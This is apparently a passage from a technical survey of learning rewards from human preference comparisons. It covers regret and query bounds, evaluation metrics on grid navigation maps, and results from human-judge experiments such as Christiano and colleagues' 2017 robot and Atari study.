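If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$. The constant $\kappa$ measures how uninformative answers can become when the gap between two runs is large. The number of states does not appear. If the agent also has to learn the transitions, the bound for episodes of $H$ steps is

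$$\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}.$$

These bounds come from the paper's theorems and differ from those in its abstract. No algorithm could improve much on the growth with $d\sqrt{T}$, because simpler problems with linear rewards have lower bounds of that order.

The computational drawback is that the agent has to search over pairs of policies, which ordinary planning methods cannot do because the score is not a sum of step rewards. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, there are about $10^{60}$ policies even if we count only those that assign one fixed move to each cell. The algorithm also makes a query in every round, so it uses $T$ queries to achieve its low regret.

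### Trading regret for queries

Wu and Sun address both problems. Their agent fits the reward to the answers so far, adds random noise to the estimated rewards and values, and plans with the result. Planning takes a reasonable amount of time because the noisy reward is still a sum over steps. The agent then compares a run of the new policy with a run of the previous one, rather than two runs of the same policy, which would often be nearly identical once the agent had almost settled on a route.

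The agent draws two reward functions from its current distribution and measures how much they differ on the reward gap between the two runs. It asks for a comparison only if this difference, averaged over such draws, exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$.

A round without a query can cost about $\varepsilon$, which adds up to $\varepsilon T$. Estimating gaps to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers. Setting $\varepsilon = T^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and ½, gives

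$$\text{regret of order } T^{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{queries of order } T^{2\beta}.$$

For 10,000 rounds, ignoring all constants, the trade-off is as follows.

| $\beta$ | Threshold | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3/8 | 0.03 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many queries. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order $T^{1-\beta}$ on every task, then on some task it needs at least order $T^{2\beta}$ queries. They proved this for contextual dueling bandits, where the agent sees a situation, picks two actions and gets a comparison, and its choice does not affect what happens next. These are tasks with one-step episodes, so the limit also applies to the wider class of tasks that Wu and Sun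 study.

The upper and lower bounds match only in their dependence on $T$. The full regret bound is

$$\varepsilon T\sqrt{d} + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the reward weights. For a task as large as the map, with $d = 32$, five steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the last term alone is at least $8 \times 10^{19}$. Two five-step runs can lose at most 10 between them, so the bound rules nothing out until the agent has played about $8 \times 10^{18}$ rounds. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how regret and queries trade off, but it cannot tell a designer how many answers to collect. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose.

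On easier tasks, an agent can avoid the trade-off between regret and queries. Ji and colleagues assume that in every situation the best action beats all the others by at least $\Delta$. In the one-step setting, regret is then at most of order $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of queries at most of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, regardless of the number of rounds. With $d = 10$ features and $\Delta = 0.1$, this gives a regret of 1,000 and 10,000 queries, ignoring constants. The agent can stop asking because it only has to estimate rewards well enough to detect a gap of $\Delta$. But it has to know $\Delta$ in advance to set its threshold, and the bound doesn't include regret from the reply picked at random.

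In other problems the conflict is more severe. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) studies actions with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. In some of its problems, no algorithm can find a near-best action with the fewest possible queries and also bring its average regret to zero, because the most informative actions also incur high regret.

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), using several judges reduces the part of the regret due to comparisons but not the part due to learning the transitions. The comparison part falls with the square root of the number of judges, so it is half as large with four judges as with one.

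### Exploring first and asking later

If only the final policy matters, the agent can finish exploring before it asks anything. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work into four stages:

1. The agent learns how the environment responds to its actions. It then selects pairs of policies with the same uncertainty score that Pacchiano and colleagues use, and runs them.
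2. The judge compares all the pairs of runs.
3. The agent fits the reward to the answers.
4. It computes the best policy for the fitted reward.

The agent can choose the pairs in advance because the score depends on the features of the runs and not on the answers. Several people can then answer at the same time, and the agent can reuse the runs to learn other people's preferences. However, the agent cannot use early answers to focus on promising policies, and the theorem does not bound the regret while the agent explores. Choosing the pairs also requires the same impractical search over policies.

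The agent needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ answers to reach a final regret of at most $\epsilon$. Zhan and colleagues calculate that the earlier algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues needs $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$. Both expressions omit the episode length and the sizes of the features and weights.

On a ten-by-ten grid with three terrain features and four moves, the number of answers required for $\epsilon = 1$ falls from about 124,000 to 4,400 if the totals of two runs never differ by more than 3. If the totals can differ by 5, it falls only from about 324,000 to 204,000, because $\kappa$ then accounts for most of the required answers.

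Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if the largest possible gap between two runs is $g$,

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible gap in total reward, where the judge almost always gives the same answer. With rewards between 0 and 0.5 per step, two runs of 100 steps can differ by 50, and $\kappa$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Two ten-step clips can differ by only 5, which gives $\kappa = 150$. Short clips would therefore make $\kappa$ much smaller, but the theorems need whole trajectories to link regret to information.

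Zhan and colleagues propose comparing single actions instead. The judge sees one state and two possible actions, and prefers the action with the higher optimal advantage. The constant $\kappa$ then depends on the largest loss from a single action. On the map, the best five-step run totals 6 and the worst, which walks back and forth in the mud, totals −20, so comparing whole runs gives a $\kappa$ of about $2 \times 10^{11}$. The worst single move, from the second mud cell back into the first, loses 7, which reduces $\kappa$ to about 1,100. But this method, like segment regret, assumes that the judge knows optimal behaviour.

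### Randomised exploration with experimental design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine random exploration with a rule for choosing queries. In their basic algorithm, the agent fits the reward weights, draws new weights from a normal distribution around the estimate, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for them. It then compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous one. The theorem does not restrict how the environment behaves, as long as the reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any weights.

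The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, where $d$ is the number of features. For ten features, the factor that depends on $d$ is about 32, compared with 1,000 in Wu and Sun's bound and 10 in the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues. It is larger than 10 because the algorithm had to be one that a computer can run.

A second version is designed only to produce a good final policy. It draws the random weights around zero instead of around the estimate, so the agent tries out whatever it is uncertain about, whether or not it looks rewarding. Cumulative regret may then grow in proportion to $T$, but the final policy has regret at most $\epsilon$ after on the order of $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The researchers leave open whether one algorithm could achieve both guarantees.

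In a third version, the agent saves the judge's time by collecting pairs of runs until they contain enough new information, and only then selecting queries from the batch. It measures information by the determinant of the matrix $V$, which grows most when comparisons cover many different directions.

For example, suppose that $V$ starts as the identity matrix and a batch contains ten pairs, nine that differ by one mud step and one that differs by one gravel step. Asking about each pair once gives a determinant of $(1+9)(1+1) = 20$. Asking four times about mud and three times about gravel also gives $(1+4)(1+3) = 20$, with seven answers instead of ten. The agent finds such a selection by repeatedly adding the query that increases the determinant most, until the determinant reaches its value for the whole batch. In this example it asks about the same gravel pair three times. This helps only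 if the judge's errors are independent, and a person who sees the same pair again may repeat her answer.

The number of batches grows with the logarithm of $T$, and the regret bound rises by only a constant factor. The worst-case number of queries does not improve, since regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ can still require on the order of $T$ answers. In a simulated test of balancing a pole on a cart, all versions performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The version with selected queries performed best and asked significantly fewer questions. The answers came from a program that knew the reward, so the test did not show how people would respond.

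### When the constants swamp the bound

The bounds on final regret give rough estimates of how many queries are needed. The table shows these estimates for ten features and a final policy whose regret is at most a tenth of the largest difference in total reward between two runs. The estimates leave out logarithmic factors and fixed constants, as well as the factors for episode length and feature size in Zhan and colleagues' theorem.

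| Largest gap | $\kappa$ | Answers, exploring first (Zhan and colleagues) | Answers, random exploration (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 260,000 | 510,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 540,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 9 million | 600,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | $5 \times 10^{10}$ | 22 million |
| 20 | $5 \times 10^8$ | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | $10^{11}$ |

Even the smallest entries are far larger than the 700 to 5,500 human answers per task that Christiano and colleagues used, and nobody could ever collect as many answers as the largest would require.

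Rescaling the rewards would not help, because the judge's error rate determines their scale. Dividing all the rewards by ten, for example, would make the Bradley–Terry rule predict many more errors than the judge makes.

The worst-case bound is also pessimistic because $\kappa$ is set as if every answer concerned the largest possible gap between two runs' totals. An agent that has narrowed its choice to a few good policies mostly compares runs with similar totals, where the slope is close to its maximum of ¼ and each answer is much more informative. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that a more refined measure of uncertainty can remove $\kappa$ from the estimate of the reward, but $\kappa$ then reappears in the regret bound.

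### Finding the best policy with help from old answers

Many projects begin with comparisons from an earlier dataset. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) let the agent start from such data and then request new comparisons. In each round it draws two models, runs the best policy for each and updates its beliefs, much as in Dueling Posterior Sampling. After $K$ rounds it outputs the best policy for the most probable model, and regret is measured only for that policy.

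The agent also accounts for how competent the earlier judge was, using two numbers. One measures how consistently she picks the run she thinks is better, and the other measures how close her idea of the reward is to the true reward. A consistent judge with the wrong idea of the reward gives clear but misleading answers.

For a fixed set of old comparisons, the final regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^3}{K}}.$$

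With eight states, four actions, five-step episodes and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives a regret of 1 after about 32,000 rounds. It also falls exponentially with the number of old comparisons if the judge was competent. That exponential decrease needs caution because the formula doesn't account for which states the old runs visited, and a thousand comparisons between runs that all kept to the road would provide no evidence about mud.

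In simulations, regret fell when the old dataset was larger, the judge was more consistent or her idea of the reward was more accurate. The agent also had lower regret than the algorithms of Novoseller and colleagues and of Pacchiano and colleagues. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm is not designed to use the old data and started without them, so that comparison partly reflects the value of the data.

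### When the agent cannot ask anything new

An agent that learns only from recorded runs cannot go back for missing information. Ren and Xie measure what is missing with the coverage coefficient

$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where the numerator is how often the best policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and the denominator is how often the policy that produced the recordings does so. If the recorded agent took the road route in one run out of ten and otherwise waded, $C$ is 10. If it never took the road, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

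Their algorithm is pessimistic. Among the rewards and values that fit the data reasonably well, it judges each policy by an unfavourable combination, and then improves the policy against that estimate. This keeps the agent from choosing a rarely recorded route because of a lucky overestimate. With $n$ recorded runs, each labelled with a noisy total, the regret is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{C/n}.$$

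With comparisons instead of totals, the dependence on $H$, $C$ and $n$ stays the same, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

For five-step episodes, $C = 10$ and a target regret of 1, the formula gives about 6,250 runs. For fifty-step episodes with the same $C$ and target, it gives about 62 million, although a regret of 1 is then a much smaller share of the possible total. Ren and Xie prove that the growth with $H^4$ is unavoidable when each run has one numerical label, even if actions have deterministic outcomes, there are only two actions and $C$ is at most 2. Their proof does not cover comparisons.

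## How well does the method do in navigation tasks, and how is that measured?

The worst-case bounds are too loose to predict how many answers an agent will need on a particular map, so researchers measure this in simulation. The standard test has five steps.

1. A researcher writes a reward function for a map and hides it from the agent.
2. The agent asks a query, and a simulated judge answers it from the hidden reward, with or without errors.
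3. The agent updates its estimate and plans the best policy for it.
4. The researcher scores that policy under the hidden reward.
5. The agent goes back to step 2 until it has used all its queries. The researcher then repeats the test with other maps, rewards and random errors, and averages the results.

Grid maps suit this test because standard planning methods can quickly find the exact best policy for a small grid, such as a ten-by-ten one. The researcher then knows the best possible return and can calculate regret without error, and any regret comes from the learned reward. For larger tasks where nobody knows the best policy, Lindner and colleagues compare against a policy trained on the true reward. If that policy is poor, the measured regret is too low.

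### Putting regret on a common scale

On the running map, the mud route has a regret of 4. That is large when the best return is 6, but it would be trivial on a map where routes earn thousands. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) therefore divides the regret by the size of the best return, which gives the mud route a shortfall of 67%. This percentage becomes misleading when the best return is close to zero. If the goal were worth 4.1 instead of 10, the road route would earn 0.1 and the mud route −3.9. The shortfall would be 4,000%, although the routes would still differ by 4.

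Normalised regret avoids this by using random behaviour as a second reference point. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, define it as

$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

where all three returns use the true reward. The best policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. If the learned policy earns 4, random moves earn −20 and the best policy earns 10, the normalised regret is 1 − 24/30 = 0.2.

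On average, an agent that moves at random on the running map takes 18.6 steps to reach the goal and earns −24.3. The mud route therefore has a normalised regret of 0.13 and the cut corner 0.10. Both figures are small because almost any direct route is far better than moving at random. A policy can also do worse than random, as in Knox and colleagues' example with a score of −12.7 on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is random, which gives a normalised regret of 13.7.

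### Counting the queries

Measuring query efficiency requires plotting regret against the number of answers. Suppose the agent starts with an 80% belief that the reward for mud is −1 and a 20% belief that it is −4, the true value. It repeatedly asks a judge to compare clips A and B, and plans using its average estimate of the mud reward. The table gives the agent's regret, averaged over the answers that a Bradley–Terry judge might give.

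| Answers so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 4 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Two answers for A are enough to make the agent switch to the road. With three to five answers, a single mistaken answer for B sends it back to the mud, and each extra answer is another chance for a mistake. After six answers, the correct ones can outweigh one mistake, and after eleven they can outweigh two.

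A common summary is the number of queries needed to reach a threshold. Here, average regret first falls below 0.2 at six answers, but it then rises above 0.2 and doesn't stay below until the eleventh answer. Anyone reporting this number therefore has to specify which crossing they counted.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of measure for a simulated human–robot system. Reaching a 10% error in predicted preferences took 958 queries when they were chosen at random, 563 when they were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a rule called Boundary Lookahead. With a linear reward model, the error levelled off above 10%, so there is no query count for that model.

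Another option is to plot performance against the number of answers the judge gives. In the example, stopping after five answers is worse than stopping after two, because the agent asks more and loses more reward. The settings that no other setting beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The best setting on it depends on how much the judge's effort counts against the reward and how many trips the agent makes. If each answer counts as a loss of 0.1 units of reward and the agent makes one trip, the total loss is 0.57 with two answers and 0.72 with six. For a hundred trips, the total loss is 37 with two answers, 12.5 with six and 6.4 with eleven.

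### Wrong weights and good routes

Researchers also measure how far the learned weights are from the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues add up the squared errors, while Wilde and colleagues measure the angle between the two lists of weights. The true weights on the running map are −1 for road, −4 for mud and 10 for the goal. The table compares three estimates for episodes that stop after 50 steps. A cosine of 1 means the angle is zero.

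| Learned road, mud and goal | Squared error | Cosine of the angle | Behaviour | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −9, 10 | 25 | 0.94 | takes the road | 0 |
| −1, −1.9, 10 | 4.4 | 0.98 | goes through the mud | 4 |
| 0.1, −4, 10 | 1.2 | 0.995 | paces along the road for 48 steps | 44 |

The estimate closest to the true reward function has by far the highest regret, because its small error makes the road reward positive, so delaying increases the total estimated reward.

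*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation between true and estimated rewards over a grid of possible features. If the features vary independently and by equal amounts, this correlation equals the cosine in the table. An estimated reward can therefore have a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward and still lead to the wrong route.

### Results on maps with objects and areas

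Lindner and colleagues tested Information Directed Reward Learning, which chooses queries about the differences between plausibly optimal policies, on random ten-by-ten grids. Each grid had 20 objects, two of each of ten types. The agent earned between −1 and 1 for standing on an object, depending on its type, and nothing for standing on the floor. A wall separated any two neighbouring cells with probability 0.3. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, so its task was to reach the best accessible object and remain there.

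The agent knew which objects were of the same type and had to learn ten rewards. In one version the judge reported the reward of a single cell, and in another she compared two cells. Comparing single cells is an easier test than comparing clips, because the agent doesn't have to work out how much each of several steps contributed to the judge's answer.

Over 30 random runs with a limited number of queries, the method found better policies than methods that chose queries at random, by information gain about the whole reward, or by how much they would change the current policy. It saved queries by ignoring objects that the agent could not reach. Its estimate of the rewards across the whole map was usually worse than theirs, so ranking the methods by reward error would have reversed the result.

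A smaller test shows why finding the highest reward is not enough either. The agent walks down a corridor to a fork and chooses a branch, where it moves back and forth at random. Every cell in one branch gives a reward of 0.8. In the other, rewards rise from 0.26 to 0.91 but average 0.62, so an agent that looks for the single best cell wrongly chooses that branch.

In a navigation task with 18 marked areas, Wilde and colleagues also found that two rules for choosing questions left equally large errors in the weights, but one led to good paths after fewer questions. Crossing an area carried a hidden penalty or reward, and travel time was the nineteenth feature. They ran 200 trials of ten questions each and measured how much more the learned path cost than the best one. Choosing questions by maximum regret brought this excess to zero in nearly all trials after five questions. With information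 gain, the median reached zero at the eighth question, but the mean was still about 15%.

The planner had only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each start-goal pair, and the simulated user answered correctly 99% of the time. Both conditions make it easier to find the best path with only a few questions.

### Deciding when to ask

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let an agent ask for help while navigating three grid maps, including an 8×8 maze and a 15×15 map divided into rooms. The goal was in a random empty cell that the agent could not identify, and stepping into lava ended the episode. At any point, the agent could ask a simulated expert to compare two possible actions, such as turning left and moving forward. The expert judged each action by the return it could lead to, so these queries resemble comparisons based on segment regret more than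 comparisons of summed reward.

The agent estimated how much an answer would improve its expected return and asked only if this estimate exceeded a threshold. The researchers compared it with an agent that asked at random moments and one that asked when it was unsure of the value of its best action. They varied how readily each agent asked and plotted average score against queries per episode.

Choosing when to ask by expected improvement generally gave the highest score for a given number of queries. On all three maps, a threshold of about 0.0012 was low enough to score above 0.5 with five to ten queries per episode. Asking when unsure did much worse than asking at random. Myers and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can reach every possible goal, so the estimated values are similar wherever the goal is. Uncertainty about those values is then a poor guide to which decisions matter.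 An agent that asks when unsure also follows a fixed rule, so it can get stuck in a state where it needs to ask but never does, whereas an agent that asks at random will eventually ask there.

### Misjudging how often the judge errs

Most of these agents assume a fixed error rate for the judge. Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when this assumption is wrong, using ten-by-ten maps with four colours of tile and a goal in the bottom right corner. One agent assumed that the judge's accuracy constant $\beta$ was 1, another was given the true value, and a third estimated it from five of the judge's answers about each of four known rewards. All three then learned a hidden reward from five answers.

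When the simulated judge was very noisy, the agent that estimated $\beta$ had much lower normalised regret than the one that assumed $\beta = 1$, and did about as well as the one that knew the true value. When the judge was more accurate than assumed, the mistaken assumption did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of $\beta$ to guess low.

To see why, suppose the agent on the running map gives equal probability to mud rewards of −1.5, −2.5 and −4, and the judge mistakenly prefers clip B in one comparison.

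| Assumed $\beta$ | Probability of the true reward after the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 | about 1 in 70 billion |

If an agent assumes the judge is almost always right, one wrong answer makes it nearly rule out the true reward function, and it would need many correct answers to recover. Assuming the judge is often wrong makes the agent learn more slowly from correct answers, but it can still correct its estimate after a wrong one.

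Guessing low increased the squared error of the learned weights but hardly changed regret. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to rewards that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour.

Other simulated judges had systematic biases. When short-sighted judges compared paths, estimating $\beta$ reduced regret substantially, but only over a narrow range of short-sightedness. Outside that range, even an agent that knew the exact bias recovered the reward poorly. In a test with demonstrations, the simulated person was short-sighted and overly influenced by extreme moments. Normalised regret was 0.37 with $\beta = 1$, 0.11 with an estimated $\beta$ and 0.05 with full knowledge of the biases.

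Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. Estimating $\beta$ helped with demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery and the game ran at six steps per second. It made no significant difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The screen showed the reward for each colour and how many steps each path spent on it, so people could compare the paths mostly by arithmetic.

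### Inventing a map to ask about

On some maps, comparing routes can't show the agent the reward for each type of terrain. For example, if gravel always lies next to mud, no route separates their rewards. CRED (counterfactual reasoning and environment design) lets the agent ask about an imagined map where a route crosses gravel without mud.

The agent draws several very different sets of weights from its current beliefs and finds the best route for each. It picks the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative, then searches for terrain changes that would make the best pair even more informative.

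Tung and colleagues tested the method on a delivery robot in a street network taken from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. The features were the length of the route and the share of each surface, such as asphalt, grass or concrete. With ten simulated users, the learned reward reached a correlation of 0.906 with the true reward after around 16 queries. An agent that generated routes from its average estimate of the reward, with some random moves, levelled off at a correlation of about 0.6 across the tasks tested.

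In the navigation task, random routes on randomly altered maps did no worse than CRED, so searching for informative maps was not clearly necessary there. The random approach did worse than CRED in the other two tasks. The random routes did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret.

In a study, 25 people each answered six navigation queries per method. The researchers told them to prefer routes that avoid asphalt and mentioned that grass may use more energy. The median correlation was 0.78 for CRED, 0.57 for random routes on altered maps and 0.38 for routes from the average estimate. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier. The researchers had translated the instructions into exact weights that participants never saw, so part of the gap from a perfect correlation may come from how people interpreted the instructions. Correlation also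 doesn't measure how much worse the robot's routes were than the best ones.

### Does the reward work on other maps?

Zero regret on one map is weak evidence of zero regret on another. The map in the running example only tests whether the agent estimates the reward for mud at below −2, so estimates of −2.5 and −9 both give zero regret. If the road takes six steps instead of four, the agent with the estimate of −2.5 goes through the mud and has a regret of 2. If the road takes ten steps, the mud route is better under the true reward, but the agent with the estimate of −9 avoids it and also has a regret of 2. Using several maps with detours of different lengths tests the estimate against several thresholds.

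In their 2025 paper on an earlier version of CRED, Tung and colleagues tested whether learned rewards generalise to new maps. The agent learned rewards for brick, gravel, sand and grass on one 15×15 map, and the researchers scored it on three others. In a second test, it learned from an invented network of 9 junctions and 12 streets, then planned on real street maps. Distances in the invented network ran from 1 to 5, while some in the real maps exceeded 400. They report that the rewards generalised effectively in both tests. They assume that the agent knows the relevant features and that the person's true reward weights stay the same from map to map.

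How well a learned reward transfers depends heavily on that first assumption. A penalty for grass applies wherever there is grass, but the area-specific weights in Wilde and colleagues' navigation task did not reliably carry over to new journeys.

### What simulated maps leave out

A simulated judge usually computes its answers from the same features the agent uses. If a real person also dislikes routes past a playground and the agent has no feature for playgrounds, more answers cannot fix the error, and the standard test with a simulated judge will not detect it. The simulated judge on a grid also has exact information about every cell, whereas a person watching a robot has to estimate distances and speeds.

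*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) examines how the display affects people's answers about robot navigation. Each participant answered the same 25 queries in virtual reality, in a flat view from above and in a flat first-person view.

*HALO* (2025) learns a navigation reward directly from camera images, without a list of terrains. People look at the robot's view and answer five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in immediate danger. The method converts their answers into a ranking of possible movements and trains the reward model on that ranking.

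In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at pictures of indoor scenes and described how fast a robot should move and how much distance it should keep. Language models turned these descriptions into rules and numerical preferences, which participants rated positively overall. The researchers tested the robot's behaviour separately, so participants did not see a robot act on the rules and preferences they rated. Their ratings therefore show that the rules sounded right to them, which is weaker evidence than approval of the resulting routes would be.

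Myers and colleagues had 22 people judge the result in a simulated highway drive. Each participant stated a preferred speed and lane, then answered questions over five drives per method. Among those who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from the preferred one by 8% when questions were chosen by expected improvement, 11% when they were chosen at random and 15% when they were chosen by uncertainty. The methods used about 8, 9 and 10 questions respectively.

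*SPLC* (2026), a method for robots that move through crowds, generates its preference labels automatically from written criteria instead of asking human judges, because people struggle to give enough accurate answers. This makes labels easier to obtain, but someone must again write down what good behaviour is, which is the task that comparisons were meant to replace.

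## Does the method work on large tasks with human judges?

Most of the navigation tests used small maps and simulated judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues tried the method on much larger tasks with human judges.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

The researchers took tasks that already had a written reward and hid it from the agent. Eight tasks involved robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven were Atari video games. They compared agents trained on people's answers, on answers from an error-free simulated judge, and on the true reward.

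The researchers removed other clues. A robot task normally ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters. They let these episodes continue and replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the games, they covered the score.

The judges were contractors, who read a short description of each task and played each game for five minutes before judging clips from it. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, for a total of between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw. This wording steers people towards judging clips by summed reward, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged without it.

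With 700 human answers per task, the agent did nearly as well on the robot tasks as one trained on the true reward, although its training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, it did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually leads to reward. On most robot tasks, a human answer was between half as effective as a simulated one and equally effective.

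The games were harder, and people answered 5,500 queries for each.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated answers matched or nearly matched the true reward |
| Seaquest | simulated answers nearly matched the true reward, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | the same with simulated answers; with human answers the agent never passed the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | simulated answers led to large improvements but never matched the true reward |
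| Enduro | human answers beat the true reward |

On most games, human answers worked as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why human answers did worse: people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and answers arrived at an uneven rate, so many covered the same stage of training. They think the method failed on Qbert because the game's short clips are confusing.

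Human answers did better than simulated ones on a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions told people to prioritise standing upright, which helped more than the small bonus for staying upright in the written reward, so the improvement came partly from the researchers' choice of instructions. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars, which an agent rarely manages by acting at random. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so the agent received useful feedback before it had passed one.

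The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no written reward, answering the comparisons themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. With about 1,300 answers, a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars for much of the episode, although changes in the background confused it. There was no true reward to measure regret against, so the evidence for these successes is video of the trained agents.

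For one game, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of answers further would soon bring little benefit. That calculation depends on cheap judges and a simulator that can run for millions of steps, which a real robot doesn't have.

### Removing one part at a time

The researchers then changed parts of the method to see which mattered. Asking every question at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so rallies went on and on, repeating the same sequence of moves.

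Early clips show only a small part of what the agent will later do. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so the judges' early answers probably contain much more evidence about missing than about scoring.

The same can happen on the running map. Suppose the early clips show road and mud but never the goal, and the judge's answers show only that mud is worse than road. If the network then gives road a positive reward, mud a negative one and the unseen goal something in between, the agent gets the most predicted reward by pacing along the road forever. If the judge kept receiving new questions, they could correct this by comparing a clip of pacing with a clip that reaches the goal.

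Another test compared choosing queries at random with choosing the pairs on which the three reward networks disagreed most. Random choice worked better on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the disagreement rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose queries by how much the answers were expected to help.

The researchers also replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, which the network learned to predict by least squares. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a total contains more information. The researchers think this is because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the totals hard to predict. In the games, they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

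### How much should a clip show?

The researchers also replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, which changed performance a great deal. They found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clips in that range. They used 1.5-second clips for the robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7-second clips for the games (25 steps).

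*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied clip length while keeping the number of answers fixed. Its agent learns from several judges with conflicting goals and fits a separate reward network for each. The test used a simulated running robot and two simulated judges, one that preferred speed and one that preferred saving energy. Each judge answered 300 queries about clips of 1, 35 or 50 steps.

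With the shorter clips, the agent improved faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 steps of experience. The agent trained on 50-step clips overtook the others and kept improving. Clip length mattered more than the choice of queries, since asking about the pairs with the most uncertain answers was only slightly better than asking at random.

This agrees with the 2017 finding that longer clips are more helpful per clip. It doesn't test whether they are worth the extra time a person spends watching them. A judge sees 50 times as many frames in a 50-step clip as in a single step.

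In their main experiments, Adikari and colleagues used four simulated tasks and up to 3,900 answers per judge. Agents trained on one reward network fitted to all the answers, or on the average of the two learned rewards, made almost no progress. The strongest baseline trained a single network to predict several rewards from everyone's answers. On a hopping robot, the new method's policies covered about 60% more of the possible trade-offs than this baseline's, as measured by hypervolume, a standard metric. On the other three tasks, the difference between the two was within one standard deviation.

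### Getting by with fewer answers

PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021) needs fewer answers than the 2017 method. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot behaviour, attributes this to PEBBLE exploring without reward at first and rescoring stored experience.

Adikari and colleagues tested their agent with each of the two steps removed in turn. Without rescoring, it did slightly worse. Without the early exploration, it learned faster at first but ended with lower returns.

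Other methods create some of their training data without the judge or the robot. SURF (2022) has the reward network label further pairs of clips. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023), the agent learns to predict the results of its actions, so the judge can compare imagined clips of behaviour that the robot has never carried out. This is safer and takes less time on the robot. The agent can also start from a few imperfect demonstrations. It imitates them with different amounts of random error and assumes that the runs with more error are worse, which produces comparisons without the judge.

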